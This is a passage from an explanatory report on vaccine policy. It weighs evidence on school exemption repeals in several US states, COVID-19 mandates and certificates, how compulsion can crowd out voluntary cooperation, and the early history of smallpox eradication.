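| Vaccination coverage | +3.3 (measles, mumps and rubella) | +4.3 (all required vaccines) |
| Nonmedical exemptions | −2.4 | −3.9 |
| Medical exemptions | +0.4 | +2.4 |

Nyathi and colleagues tested whether the 3.3-point gain could be due to chance by repeating the state-level analysis for each of the other states, as if it had also changed its law in 2016. California's gain was the second largest of 43, just inside the top 5%, the standard they had set in advance. The largest was North Dakota's, at 3.6 points, although they found no new statewide vaccination policy there. North Dakota has about 10,000 kindergartners to California's 521,000, so a small number of children can shift its rate. The fall in California's nonmedical exemptions is more convincing, because the only larger fall was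 in Vermont, which had abolished its own philosophical exemptions in 2015.

The drop in exemptions does not account for the whole gain in coverage. In the state analysis, exemptions of both kinds fell by a combined 2 points, while coverage rose by 3.3. These figures need not add up exactly, since each was estimated against a different synthetic California, but some of the extra children had probably had neither an exemption nor all their doses. In 2015 California had also begun teaching school staff when they could admit such children conditionally. Nyathi and colleagues thought this effort was too limited to distort their results much, but better enforcement of the old rule may still explain part of the gain.

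Vaccination coverage rose most in the counties where it had been lowest. Between 2015 and 2017, the change ranged from a 6-point fall in Sierra County to a 26-point rise in Trinity County, and coverage fell in 12 of the 57 counties. The number of counties with coverage too low for herd immunity dropped from 24 to 12, which matters more for preventing outbreaks than the state average. Some of the improvement in low-coverage counties may be statistical, since a county with an unusually bad year tends to look better the next year with or without a new law.

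Nyathi and colleagues had only two years of data from after the change, so they could not tell whether the gains would last.

### New York and Italy

In June 2019, after two large measles outbreaks, New York went further than California, which had let children with existing exemptions keep them as they moved up through the grades. New York ended all nonmedical exemptions at once and gave families 14 days to show that a child had at least started the required vaccinations. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* (Correira, Kamstra and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,632 schools outside New York City for ten school years. When the law took effect, average coverage rose by 5.5 percentage points in nonpublic schools and 0.9 in public schools.

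Coverage rose more in nonpublic schools than in public schools because public schools already averaged 97.6% and had little room to improve. The average nonpublic school was at 84.1%, and about a tenth of its pupils had an exemption. After the law, those exemptions almost disappeared, but coverage rose by only about half as much as exemptions fell. Many children may have been partway through their doses, since coverage in nonpublic schools kept rising by about a point a year.

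Correira and colleagues compared New York only with its own past, not with other states. The outbreaks that led to the law must have frightened some parents into vaccinating, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted two of the three later school years. However, coverage in nonpublic schools had gradually fallen from 88.1% in 2012–13 to 84.1% in 2018–19, then rose to 89.1% in a single year, and the law very likely explains at least part of that rise.

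In 2017 Italy raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten, adding measles among others. Nurseries and preschools must turn away children under six who have not had the required vaccines. Older children can stay in school, but their parents risk a fine of €100 to €500. According to Italy's health ministry, the share of two-year-olds with a first dose of measles vaccine rose from 87.3% in 2016 to 94.5% in 2019. That is a larger gain than California's, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the law's effect from other causes. Coverage had already risen by two points in the year before the law, and Italy had about 5,000 measles cases in 2017, which gave parents another reason to vaccinate.

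### Medical exemptions as a way out

Parents who object to a requirement can look for another exemption. In California the share of kindergartners with a medical exemption roughly tripled within two years. It rose in every county, and in Plumas County it went from 1.0% to 10.3%. Officials suspected that many of these exemptions were fraudulent. But the law also let doctors cite reasons that don't make vaccination dangerous for the child, such as a family's medical history. The legislature tightened the rules in 2019.

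New York avoided the problem. Shortly after the repeal, officials there narrowed the definition of a medical exemption and required detailed paperwork for it, and the rate of medical exemptions fell slightly. Correira and colleagues think the stricter paperwork may explain the difference from California. If so, how much of the law's effect was lost depended on a detail in how the exemption rules were written.

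Maine abolished nonmedical exemptions through a 2019 law that took effect in September 2021. Gromis and Faherty (2026), in *School-entry vaccine exemptions in Maine before and after public law 154, 2018-2023*, found that medical exemptions then rose and began to cluster in particular kindergartens. The share of Maine kindergartners with any exemption still fell from 4.6% in the year before the law took effect to 0.8% in October 2024, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Kindergartners with exemptions from having immunizations*. Yet 18 schools had exemption rates above 5%, including one with 26.7%.

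### Homeschooling

Families can also leave the school, which makes coverage figures harder to interpret because they include only enrolled children. In a school with 90 vaccinated pupils and 10 with exemptions, coverage rises from 90% to 100% if the law persuades all ten families to vaccinate. It also rises to 100% if all ten leave to homeschool, even though no more children have been vaccinated. The school is safer either way, but the ten children who left can still catch measles at church or in a shop and pass it on.

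California's law gave parents who objected to vaccination a reason to homeschool, because it exempted homeschooled children from the requirement. In *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions*, Patel, McFadden and colleagues (2022) tested whether homeschooling increased among children from kindergarten to eighth grade. The homeschooled share of pupils rose from 0.8% in 2012–13 to 1.9% in 2019–20, but it had been growing before the law, and they found no significant increase after accounting for the earlier trend.

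That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the margin of error on Patel and colleagues' main estimate was about two percentage points in each direction, as large as the entire share of children who were homeschooled. Their counts are also consistent with an effect. Homeschooling grew by about 9,000 children in the three years before the law, from some 35,000 to 44,000, and by about 42,000 in the four years after it. The national rise in homeschooling may explain the faster growth, but nobody can tell without a comparison state. Patel and colleagues also warned that their finding depended on parents having easier ways to avoid the law, such as medical exemptions and schools that enforced it loosely. One earlier study found that the number of pupils overdue for a vaccine had more than quadrupled.

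Reports from Maine suggest a larger exodus. In the five years since nonmedical exemptions ended, schools have dropped 200 pupils because of their vaccination status, and another 7,000 have left the public system for homeschooling, according to state figures in Smith (2026), *Maine changed its vaccine exemptions 5 years ago. What's the impact?*

The law clearly accounts for the 200. In some other cases, the reason a child left is also clear. James Childs, who regards some vaccines as sinful, has paid for remote lessons since August 2026 because his son could not start eighth grade at a public school in Turner, Maine. On December 3, the US Supreme Court turned down his emergency request for a religious exemption (Associated Press, *Supreme Court declines to grant Maine school vaccine exemption*, 2026). The refusal does not settle whether Maine's law is constitutional.

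The 7,000 families left after the law, but not necessarily because of it. The law took effect during the pandemic, when parents nationwide were trying homeschooling. Michigan still offered waivers in 2020, yet its public enrolment fell by more than 4% that year, and most departing families chose homeschooling, according to research reported by The Maine Wire (2021), a conservative news site. Public school enrolment has since fallen in most states. Reason Foundation's *Latest data shows just 10 states have avoided K-12 public school enrollment decreases* attributes part of the decline to record dissatisfaction with public schools and to public money that helps parents pay for private ones. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need Maine's homeschooling figures from before 2021 and those of a similar state that kept its exemptions. They could also ask parents why they left.

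### Michigan's compulsory lesson

Michigan, which had the fourth-highest exemption rate in the country in 2014, took a milder approach. From January 2015, parents could still get a nonmedical waiver, but they first had to book and attend a session on vaccines at their local health department. The requirement covers children in childcare and preschool, kindergartners, seventh-graders and anyone new to a school district, according to Oakland County's *Nonmedical Waiver Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

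The share of kindergartners with waivers fell by 32% in the first year after Michigan required parents to attend an education session to get one, according to KFF Health News' *Michigan Found a Way To Reduce School Vaccine Waivers. Until It Backfired*. The inconvenience of attending probably contributed more to the drop than the lesson did. Juan Marquez, the medical director for two counties, said that they had issued 10,000 waivers in ten years and that the sessions had changed the minds of maybe one or two people. Parents who had signed waivers because it was easy would have had their children vaccinated instead, so most of them would never have attended a session. The requirement works much better on careless parents, whom a small inconvenience can sway, than on parents with firm objections. The lessons may also have been poor, since Bridge Michigan reported that they had no standard curriculum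 and varied widely between counties.

Waivers started to rise again after the first year, and rose further once the pandemic began. Parents began shouting at nurses during the sessions, and Marquez came to see the meetings as unsafe for staff. Jennifer Wortz, a Republican state representative, told a rally that her own session had been a "very negative experience". Marquez also said that resentment had made it harder to trace the contacts of people with measles, so the rule may also have harmed other work that depends on cooperation.

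The state's use of an administrative rule may have added to the anger. Health officials chose this route instead of asking for a law because Republicans controlled the legislature and the governor's office, and a group opposed to mandates called it "a stealth move". In Maine, by contrast, voters chose by 73% to 27% in a March 2020 referendum to keep the repeal of exemptions. People in laboratory experiments often cooperate more under rules they have chosen, and Maine's law has lasted. But the two rules differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

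By spring 2026 Michigan was easing its requirement and had helped more than 30 counties replace the session with an online course of 20 to 30 minutes, though parents still had to go to the health department for a signature. St. Clair County lets them do everything online. In Livingston County, which tried the easier process first, waivers rose at the same rate as in the rest of the state, although state officials had feared a sharp increase. By then, apparently, most parents who wanted a waiver were determined enough to sit through a meeting.

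The word "backfired" in the KFF Health News title overstates the evidence. Exemptions have also risen in states that never required a lesson, so Michigan's might have risen as much without one. The reports of abuse and resentment are credible, but they don't show that the lessons made anybody refuse a vaccine.

### Record exemptions and Florida's attempt at repeal

In 2025–26, about 155,000 kindergartners nationally, or 4.2%, had a vaccine exemption, the fourth record rate in a row. Rates rose in 41 states, according to Associated Press' *US school vaccination rates inch down yet again, exemptions reach record high* (2026). The rate was 17.5% in Idaho and below 0.5% in Connecticut, which repealed its nonmedical exemptions in 2021. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) reports that measles vaccine coverage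 was below 95% in all but 11 states.

In September 2025 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, began a campaign to go beyond exemptions and make Florida the first state to abolish school vaccine requirements. The campaign failed in the legislature, which their own party controlled. On April 28, 2026 the Republican speaker of the Florida House, Daniel Perez, refused to bring the matter to the floor (Sheridan, 2026, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*). Perez said he was concerned about children in school without vaccines "that have been working for decades".

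Ladapo then turned to the requirements that his department could remove by itself. In August he approved a proposal to stop requiring vaccines against hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. The measles requirement is in a statute, so it stays unless lawmakers repeal it, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida proposes dropping 4 vaccines from school entry requirements*. Officials removed a new exemption for moral and ethical beliefs from the plan before a public hearing on October 8, according to Sexton (2026), *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration’s proposed vax rule*. Later that month the department paused the rest of the plan after opponents filed a legal petition (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*). DeSantis leaves office on January 5, 2027.

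Putting the measles requirement into law helped protect it, because a governor and a surgeon general who both opposed it could not remove it without the legislature. Public opinion probably strengthened legislators' resistance to removing it. In a national poll by KFF and the *Washington Post*, 81% of parents supported school vaccine requirements, according to Michigan Public's *So far, Florida has failed to end vaccine mandates* (2026). WLRN's *Florida's plan to end vaccine mandates hits a road bump* (2026) reports that state legislators across the country introduced at least 350 anti-vaccine bills in 2025, and most did not pass.

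Measles returned despite the laws that survived. By early December 2026, it had killed 15 people in the United States that year, according to state health department figures that Robinson cites. PAHO withdrew elimination status in November, as it does when one chain of infection has continued for at least twelve months. That can happen while average vaccination coverage is still fairly high.

### Changed laws and falling trust

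Changes in the law explain little of the national decline. Measles vaccine coverage among kindergartners fell by 2.8 percentage points between 2019–20 and 2025–26, even though Maine and Connecticut made their laws stricter and most attempts to loosen requirements failed. Exemptions rose in 41 states in a single year, far too many for new state laws to be the main reason. Medical exemptions have stayed level, so illness isn't the reason either. More parents are using exemptions that earlier parents also had, which suggests that parents' beliefs, or whom they trust, have changed. James Campbell of the American Academy of Pediatrics mainly blames confusion over federal changes to vaccine advice, but the decline began years before those changes.

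The law has more influence on what distrustful parents do. A suspicious parent in Idaho can claim an exemption, whereas one in Connecticut has to vaccinate, find a medical reason or leave. The gap between 17.5% and 0.5% exaggerates the law's effect, because states whose residents favour vaccines are more likely to pass strict laws. California's estimated gain of 3.3 points is a better guide. It is slightly larger than the national decline since 2019–20, so a similar law in every state might roughly reverse that decline if parents responded as Californians did in 2016. They may not, because opposition has hardened since then. Legislatures are also least likely to pass such a law where distrust is greatest.

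Exemptions don't explain all of the shortfall. In 2025–26, 7.6% of kindergartners lacked full measles vaccination on their school records, but only 4.2% had an exemption from any vaccine. At least 3.4%, or roughly 125,000 children, were in school with neither an exemption nor a record of full measles vaccination. Some had probably been vaccinated but lacked the paperwork, and others were still catching up on doses. States could reach many of them by enforcing existing laws with reminders and firm deadlines, without removing any exemptions.

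## COVID-19 mandates: effects on vaccination and on public consent

COVID-19 mandates were a harder test of compulsion than school requirements, which apply to children and mostly cover vaccines used for decades. The COVID-19 rules applied to adults, who could lose a job or entry to restaurants, and governments often imposed them under emergency powers. The vaccines were less than a year old when governments began to require them, and American regulators had at first allowed them only under an emergency authorisation. On July 26, 2021 the US Justice Department published a legal opinion that this status did not prevent employers from requiring vaccination, and states then issued mandates for groups such as health workers, according to Howard-Williams, Soelaeman and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between State-Issued COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Vaccine Administration Rates*.

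### Partial protection and harm to others

The usual argument for requiring adults to be vaccinated is that refusal endangers other people. This argument is strong for measles, because vaccinated people rarely catch the virus and so rarely pass it on. It was less clear for COVID-19. *Scope and Spatio-Temporal Patterns of Workplace Vaccination Mandates During the COVID-19 Pandemic* points out that the manufacturers' trials measured protection against symptoms and were not designed to measure transmission. The vaccines' protection against infection also faded and was weaker against the Omicron variant, which reached the United States by December 2021.

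A small change to the earlier herd immunity formula shows why this matters. Suppose vaccination prevents a share *e* of the infections that would otherwise pass through a vaccinated person. If a share *p* of people are vaccinated and nobody has immunity from an earlier infection, each case leads on average to

R = (1 − *e* × *p*) × R0

new cases. For a disease with an R0 of 5, a vaccine with an *e* of 0.9 stops the spread when 89% of people have had it. If *e* is 0.5, each case still leads to 2.5 new ones when everybody is vaccinated.

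A mandate for the second vaccine can slow an epidemic and keep hospital beds free, but it can't produce herd immunity. More of the benefit goes to the vaccinated person, so someone who refuses is free-riding less and mainly risking her own health, which many people think adults are entitled to do. Refusing still does some harm to others. The review *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* describes research that found college vaccine mandates prevented 339 cases per 100,000 residents in the surrounding counties.

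### Certificates in Europe and Israel

Many governments required a certificate for entry to places such as restaurants and sports events, rather than ordering people to vaccinate. People could usually get one by showing that they had been vaccinated, recently tested negative or recovered from the disease. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer studied six countries that introduced certificates between April and August 2021. They compared these countries with 19 others using synthetic control, the method that researchers had applied to California's school law.

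Vaccinations rose from about 20 days before the certificates took effect until about 40 days after (University of Oxford, 2021). The increase was large in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, where coverage had been below average. Mills and Rüttenauer found no significant effect in Germany, where coverage was already higher, or in Denmark, which was short of vaccine. People under 30 responded most. When Switzerland required certificates only for nightclubs and large events, the biggest increase was among people under 20, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science. Many of them had probably just not got round to being vaccinated, since people who feared the vaccine would be unlikely to take it just to enter a nightclub.

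*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* followed three of these countries until the end of 2021. The table gives the share of the population with at least one dose.

| Country | When certificates were announced | End of 2021 | Estimate for end of 2021 without certificates | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 points |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 points |
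| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 points |

In Germany, the effect of certificates became statistically significant only in late November, after the government extended them to workplaces. This agrees with Mills and Rüttenauer, who found no effect there in the summer. The French and Italian gains are several times California's 3.3 points, but California started with much higher coverage and so had less room to improve.

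The effect on infections is harder to judge. Compared with the control countries, cases fell after certification in France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland but rose in Israel and Denmark. Governments often introduced certificates because cases were already rising, so a later rise does not mean the certificates failed. *The impact of COVID-19 certification mandates on the number of cases* found a reduction in every UK country except England, where the arrival of Omicron may have hidden one.

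Outright mandates have a more mixed record in Europe. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* compared eight countries and found that daily doses rose after every introduction of certificates. After mandates, daily doses rose for a time in Italy and kept falling in Austria. But mandates tended to come late, when most willing people had already had their doses and daily doses would have fallen anyway.

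### Mandates in American workplaces and cities

The best American evidence concerns health workers. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* (Wang, Stoecker and colleagues, 2024) uses a national survey of 31,142 of them to compare 15 states and Washington, DC, which announced mandates in the summer of 2021, with 29 states that did not. The announcements raised the share of vaccinated workers by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the group and the week. About 88% of the workers in mandate states had already been vaccinated, so the gain of 3.5 points in the full sample was equal to more than a quarter of those who were left.

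The effect appeared in the first four weeks and then faded. Since vaccination can't be undone, the effect most likely faded because other states caught up. On September 9, 2021, the federal government announced that it would require vaccination in all the health facilities it funds, which gave workers in every state a reason to get vaccinated.

As with school exemptions, much of a mandate's effect depends on how easy the alternative is. Wang and colleagues found a significant effect only in states that did not let workers take regular tests instead. From July 2021, New York City's employees had to get vaccinated or take a weekly test, and the city ended the testing option that autumn. *Increases In COVID-19 Vaccination Among NYC Municipal Employees* (2023) found that their vaccination rate rose faster than other residents' only after the testing option ended.

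Using data on whole populations, Howard-Williams and colleagues estimated that state mandates for workers led about 635,000 people to get a first dose within eight weeks, 11.5% of all first doses in those states during that time. They suggest that a mandate may also encourage people it doesn't cover, but their data did not show who the 635,000 people were, so all of them could have been workers covered by the mandates.

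The evidence on cities is contradictory. Cohn and colleagues studied New York City between July and November 2021, when it required proof of vaccination for indoor venues, introduced employer mandates and offered cash payments. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* (Natalia, Delporte and colleagues, 2023) reports their finding that vaccination rose more in the city (16.9 percentage points) than in places without this combination. It is not known how much each measure contributed.

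A later study of nine cities, including New York, looked at indoor mandates alone and found no consistent effect on first doses, cases or deaths. In a news release quoted by Pharmacy Times, the study's corresponding author, Elijah Neilson, said that vaccination rates were already high by then and that many of those still unvaccinated were deeply hesitant. City rules are also easy to avoid, because a diner can drive to the next town. They had drawbacks too. In New York, according to Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*, three-quarters of restaurants reported staff problems because of the mandate, and the city dismissed 1,430 of its workers for refusing vaccination.

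Natalia and colleagues reviewed 45 studies from many countries and concluded that certificates generally raised vaccination, but not among people strongly opposed to the vaccines. Michigan's compulsory lessons had similarly done little to change determined parents' minds.

### Did mandates put people off other vaccines?

A mandate could raise uptake of one vaccine and still do harm if it made people less willing to accept the next. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards argued in 2024 that COVID-19 vaccine mandates in the United States had reduced willingness to get later vaccines. They compared states that had mandated COVID-19 vaccination for some groups with states that had banned such requirements. Vaccination did not change significantly around the time of the mandates, and the mandate states had lower uptake of COVID-19 boosters and of flu vaccines for adults and children, according to CIDRAP's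 *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*. Rains and Richards attributed the lower uptake to psychological reactance, or resistance to a demand that seems to threaten one's freedom.

Rains and Richards had controlled for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate, so they in effect compared states with the same rate. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran the analysis without that one control, and all three results changed sign. In this table, a negative number means lower uptake in mandate states.

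| Outcome | With the control | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 boosters | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Adult flu vaccine | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Child flu vaccine | −0.179 | +0.079 |

An invented example shows how the control can mislead. Suppose that half the people who are willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine later get a booster, and nobody else does. In a state with a mandate, 65% of people are willing and the mandate brings in another 5%, so 70% are vaccinated. In a state that banned mandates, 70% are willing and all of them are vaccinated. Because the vaccination rates match, the analysis treats the two states as alike. But booster uptake is 32.5% in the first and 35% in the second, so the mandate seems to have reduced it by 2.5 percentage points, although it did not affect anyone's decision to get a booster.

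Statisticians call this collider bias. It can arise when researchers control for something that both the policy and people's attitudes affect. The same mistake once made smoking in pregnancy appear to protect babies, because researchers had controlled for birth weight, which smoking reduces.

The bias arises only if mandates affected COVID-19 vaccination, and Rains and Richards had found no significant effect. Fitzgerald replied that they had too little data to detect a small effect, and that studies with more data, including those by Mills and Rüttenauer and by Cohn and colleagues, had found strong effects.

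Rains and Richards replied with new analyses that added two measures from before the mandates: attitudes to mandates in January 2021 and flu vaccination in 2018–19. They again found lower uptake in mandate states. They defended the disputed control by arguing that reactance depends on how people already feel about a restriction. In *Response to “Reply to Fitzgerald”* (2024), Fitzgerald pointed out that the new measures already captured those feelings, so the control was no longer needed. Rains and Richards had not published the files behind their reply, so he reconstructed their analysis as closely as he could. When he removed the control, every result changed sign again.

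Fitzgerald is right about the error, so the evidence that mandates put people off other vaccines is very weak. As he warned in his first article, his own figures are not evidence that mandates encouraged other vaccinations either. The states that adopted mandates differed from those that banned them in politics, wealth and much else. His later models added measures of earlier attitudes, but these hardly predicted booster uptake, so they may have adjusted for little of the original difference between the states.

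### State bans on proof of vaccination

If vaccine mandates provoke resistance, banning them might reduce it. Brosi, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, studied 21 states that in 2021 banned governments, and in some cases businesses, from requiring proof of COVID-19 vaccination. They compared counties within 150 miles of the state border on each side. After governors imposed a ban by executive order, weekly first doses among people under 65 rose by 38% to 44% relative to counties across the border, for about eight weeks. Bans passed by legislatures had no significant effect, and neither did all the bans combined.

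Brosi and colleagues attribute the increase to reactance: residents who felt threatened by talk of "vaccine passports" relaxed once their governor had protected their choice, and then chose to vaccinate. The executive orders used stronger language about liberty than the laws did, and more of them covered private businesses.

If this is right, the effect should be largest where distrust was greatest. Consistent with that, the rise in the fifth and sixth weeks was 128% in counties where many people were strongly hesitant about the vaccine, compared with 36% in less hesitant counties. Voting patterns fit the prediction poorly, since the rise in the same weeks was 49% in counties where Donald Trump had won more than about 70% of the vote and 42% elsewhere, a gap much smaller than the margin of error. Counties with fewer graduates had a smaller rise than others in the first two weeks and a larger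 one later.

Timing could also explain the result. Six of the ten executive orders came in April 2021, when vaccines became available to all American adults. Only one of the eleven legislated bans came before April 29. If neighbouring states opened vaccination to younger adults on different dates, or received supplies at different speeds, doses could have jumped around the time of an executive order for reasons unrelated to it. Brosi and colleagues controlled for calendar date and some state policies, but they acknowledge that other events may have affected the result.

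Brosi and colleagues had also prepared for the opposite finding, which they would have explained by saying that a ban made the pandemic seem less serious and so reduced vaccination. Their county data can't show what people were thinking. States also didn't announce their mandates for workers until that summer, so the spring bans removed a requirement that people feared but that didn't yet exist. The study is therefore poor evidence about what actual mandates do. Brosi and colleagues support their view by citing Rains and Richards' finding on boosters, but they don't mention Fitzgerald's correction.

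### German attitudes to compulsion

In *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, Schmelz (2020) surveyed 4,799 Germans in spring 2020 about five measures: a contact-tracing app, vaccination, masks, and limits on travel and on meeting people. Respondents rated how far they would agree to follow each measure themselves if the government strongly recommended it, and if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

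Enforcement lowered average agreement with three of the five measures and made no difference for masks and travel. The largest drop was for the app, which 36% of respondents fully agreed to use if it were voluntary and 18% if it were compulsory. About half of the respondents gave the same answer in both cases. Depending on the measure, 25% to 40% agreed less under enforcement and 12% to 28% agreed more.

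Germans who distrusted the government were more averse to enforcement of each of the five measures. Those who thought that most people can be trusted were also more averse, perhaps because they found enforcement unnecessary or insulting. People who had grown up in communist East Germany were less averse to enforcement than West Germans.

Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, asked 2,653 of the same people the vaccine questions again that autumn. Daily infections had risen fifteenfold, yet the share who fully agreed to compulsory vaccination had fallen from 44% to 28%. Agreement to voluntary vaccination had hardly changed, at about two-thirds, so doubts about the vaccine were not the main reason. Support for compulsion fell most among people who had lost trust in public institutions, but average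 trust stayed high, so a general loss of trust cannot explain the fall. A vaccine was also much closer by then, and people may object more to a mandate that could soon apply to them.

A third survey followed in May 2021. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, report that only 3.3% of the 2,018 people who answered all three surveys opposed voluntary vaccination every time, while 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of those who always opposed compulsory vaccination had at some point been willing to vaccinate voluntarily. Careless answers could make opposition look less stable than it was. Schmelz and Bowles calculated that if about a third of answers were random, the true figures would be 5.9% and 30.1%, still a roughly fivefold difference.

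These surveys measured attitudes, not conduct. Schmelz and Bowles asked whether people would be comfortable with vaccination, because someone can resent a law and still obey it. In May 2021, 73% of respondents were willing to be vaccinated or already fully vaccinated, and by late July 73% of German adults had had at least one dose, so the answers about voluntary vaccination predicted behaviour well. The answers about compulsion can't be checked in the same way because Germany had no general mandate. In France and Italy, certificates raised vaccination substantially, so any resentment they caused did not outweigh the incentive to comply.

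### How crowding out might work

Crowding out occurs when enforcing cooperation, or paying for it, makes people less willing to cooperate. The simplest mechanism is reactance, which economists call control aversion. In the German surveys, people who said that compulsory vaccination would restrict their freedom were much less willing to accept it, but no less willing to get vaccinated by choice.

Compulsion may also lead people to treat vaccination as a legal question rather than a moral one. A person who would have got vaccinated to protect her neighbours may stop thinking about them once an official makes the decision for her. Schmelz and Bowles found that respondents who described themselves as more willing to help others were more likely to support voluntary, but not compulsory, vaccination.

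A mandate can also affect people's beliefs. Some may infer that the vaccine must be bad if the government has to force it on them, or that officials do not trust them to behave responsibly. And a neighbour's vaccination is much weaker evidence that she thinks the vaccine is safe if she was forced to get it.

Schmelz and Bowles built this last effect into a model, which a simplified version with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that 30% of people want the vaccine when nobody has had it and 90% when everybody has, and that the share rises steadily in between. Under a voluntary policy, coverage grows until everyone who wants the vaccine has had it, which happens at 75%. Suppose a mandate lowers the 30% to 25% and the 90% to 75%. If officials then enforce coverage of 90%, only 70% of people want the vaccine, so 20% have had it against their will.

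Whether a mandate is better than a voluntary policy depends on how much vaccination coverage the country needs. If 75% is enough, the mandate causes unnecessary resentment. If the country needs 90%, a voluntary policy falls short, and the government has to accept some resentment or find a way to make more people willing to get vaccinated.

The effect of a mandate also depends on its timing. Early in 2021 most unvaccinated Germans were willing to be vaccinated and were waiting for a dose, so a mandate would have done little to raise vaccination and would have risked their goodwill. Schmelz and Bowles estimated that by late July a mandate would have had little net effect on the attitudes of those still unvaccinated. They were more concerned that it might make people who had vaccinated promptly less willing to get the boosters they would need.

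Enforcement can also make people more willing to cooperate, an effect Schmelz and Bowles call crowding in. They cite a public goods game in which players who were exempt from punishment contributed more when they knew that other players would be punished for free-riding. Schmelz and Bowles expected less resistance to a mandate if people understood its purpose and were convinced that the problem was serious and the remedy effective.

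### Norms of reciprocity

Some political scientists have proposed relying less on penalties and more on norms of reciprocity, under which people do their share as long as others do theirs. Ostrom found that such norms can sustain cooperation in many kinds of community. In an epidemic, officials could publicise how many people have already been vaccinated, invite public pledges and ask respected local figures to speak. They could also present vaccination to conservatives as a way to protect their freedom or their town.

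This approach avoids the harms of compulsion and preserves the value of voluntary vaccination as a signal to others. But its supporters acknowledge that people copy their own group more than the public at large. In a town where most people have refused the vaccine, an accurate report of what the neighbours are doing is a reason to refuse it. Much of the evidence comes from less divisive matters, such as recycling and saving energy, so the effect on uptake of a politicised vaccine is uncertain.

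Voluntary vaccination sometimes reached very high levels, as in the German state of Bremen, where 97% of adults had been vaccinated before partial mandates began in late 2021. The rate for Germany as a whole was lower and grew only slowly after July that year. Schmelz and Bowles concluded that governments need persuasion even when they use mandates, because no state can enforce vaccination on everyone who objects. They also applied reciprocity to governments, warning that a mandate may damage trust most where leaders had promised not to impose one, as Germany's had.

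## Case histories: smallpox, the ozone layer, nuclear power and gene synthesis

In each of these four cases, a few selfish or careless participants could have ruined the result for everyone. A government can enforce compulsory vaccination with courts and fines, but the World Health Organization (WHO) had neither when it set out to eradicate smallpox. No higher authority governed the countries that agreed to protect the ozone layer. American nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate, and firms that make DNA to order began checking their customers before any law required it.

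### Smallpox

Eradication requires every country to succeed, because a disease that survives in one can return to all the others. Yugoslavia had been free of smallpox for about forty years when a pilgrim brought it home from Iraq in 1972. The virus infected 175 people and killed 35 of them, and the government vaccinated some 18 million people to stop it.

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, first adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, but governments provided little money. In 1966 the Assembly voted special funds for a second attempt, which began in January 1967 with a ten-year target. An estimated 10 to 15 million people in 44 countries caught smallpox in 1967, according to the 1977 paper *Smallpox eradication*. The decision to try again was controversial because a global campaign to eradicate malaria was failing in its twelfth year. Healio's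 *Pivotal strategies in smallpox eradication* (2013) gives this history.

The first attempt had relied on mass vaccination. That is slow in a large, poor country, and the people whom vaccinators miss often live close together. The second attempt added surveillance and containment. Health workers searched for cases instead of waiting for hospitals to report them. They isolated each patient, traced the patient's contacts, and vaccinated them and their neighbours. They then watched the area until enough time had passed without a new case. It helped that the vaccine could protect people who received it within a few days after exposure.

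Simple arithmetic explains why the combination worked. Suppose that each case would infect five people if nobody were immune. To stop the spread, mass vaccination alone would have to make 80% of people immune. If only 60% are immune, each case still infects two people. But if a team reaches the patient's contacts in time to prevent more than half of those infections, the average falls below one and the outbreak dies out. The American doctor William Foege tried this approach in eastern Nigeria in late 1966 because vaccine was short. Smallpox disappeared there within months, although less than half of the population had been vaccinated.

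Containment fails if people hide cases, and local officials often hid them because they expected to be blamed for outbreaks. The programme therefore did not rely on officials to report honestly. In India, more than 100,000 health workers went from house to house looking for patients, and people who reported a case could claim a cash reward. This was part of an intensified effort that began in 1973 in the last five countries with smallpox. The historian Paul Greenough has documented teams in South Asia that broke into homes and vaccinated people by force.

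The campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. Countries with smallpox paid $200 million of the total and international donors $98 million. Donors also sent vaccine, and the Soviet Union alone gave more than a billion doses. This help partly solved the problem Barrett identified, that the last country with a disease counts only its own gain from eliminating it. The donors were partly acting in their own interest, because smallpox vaccination, quarantine and the treatment of vaccine complications cost the world about $1 billion a year. Eradication would therefore repay the campaign's entire cost in about four months.

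WHO could not order any country to take part. It checked vaccine quality, supplied experts and published regular reports of where smallpox remained, which embarrassed governments that fell behind. It also kept countries from declaring eradication too early. According to the Center for Global Development, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, but the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated only in May 1980, after two more years of searching.

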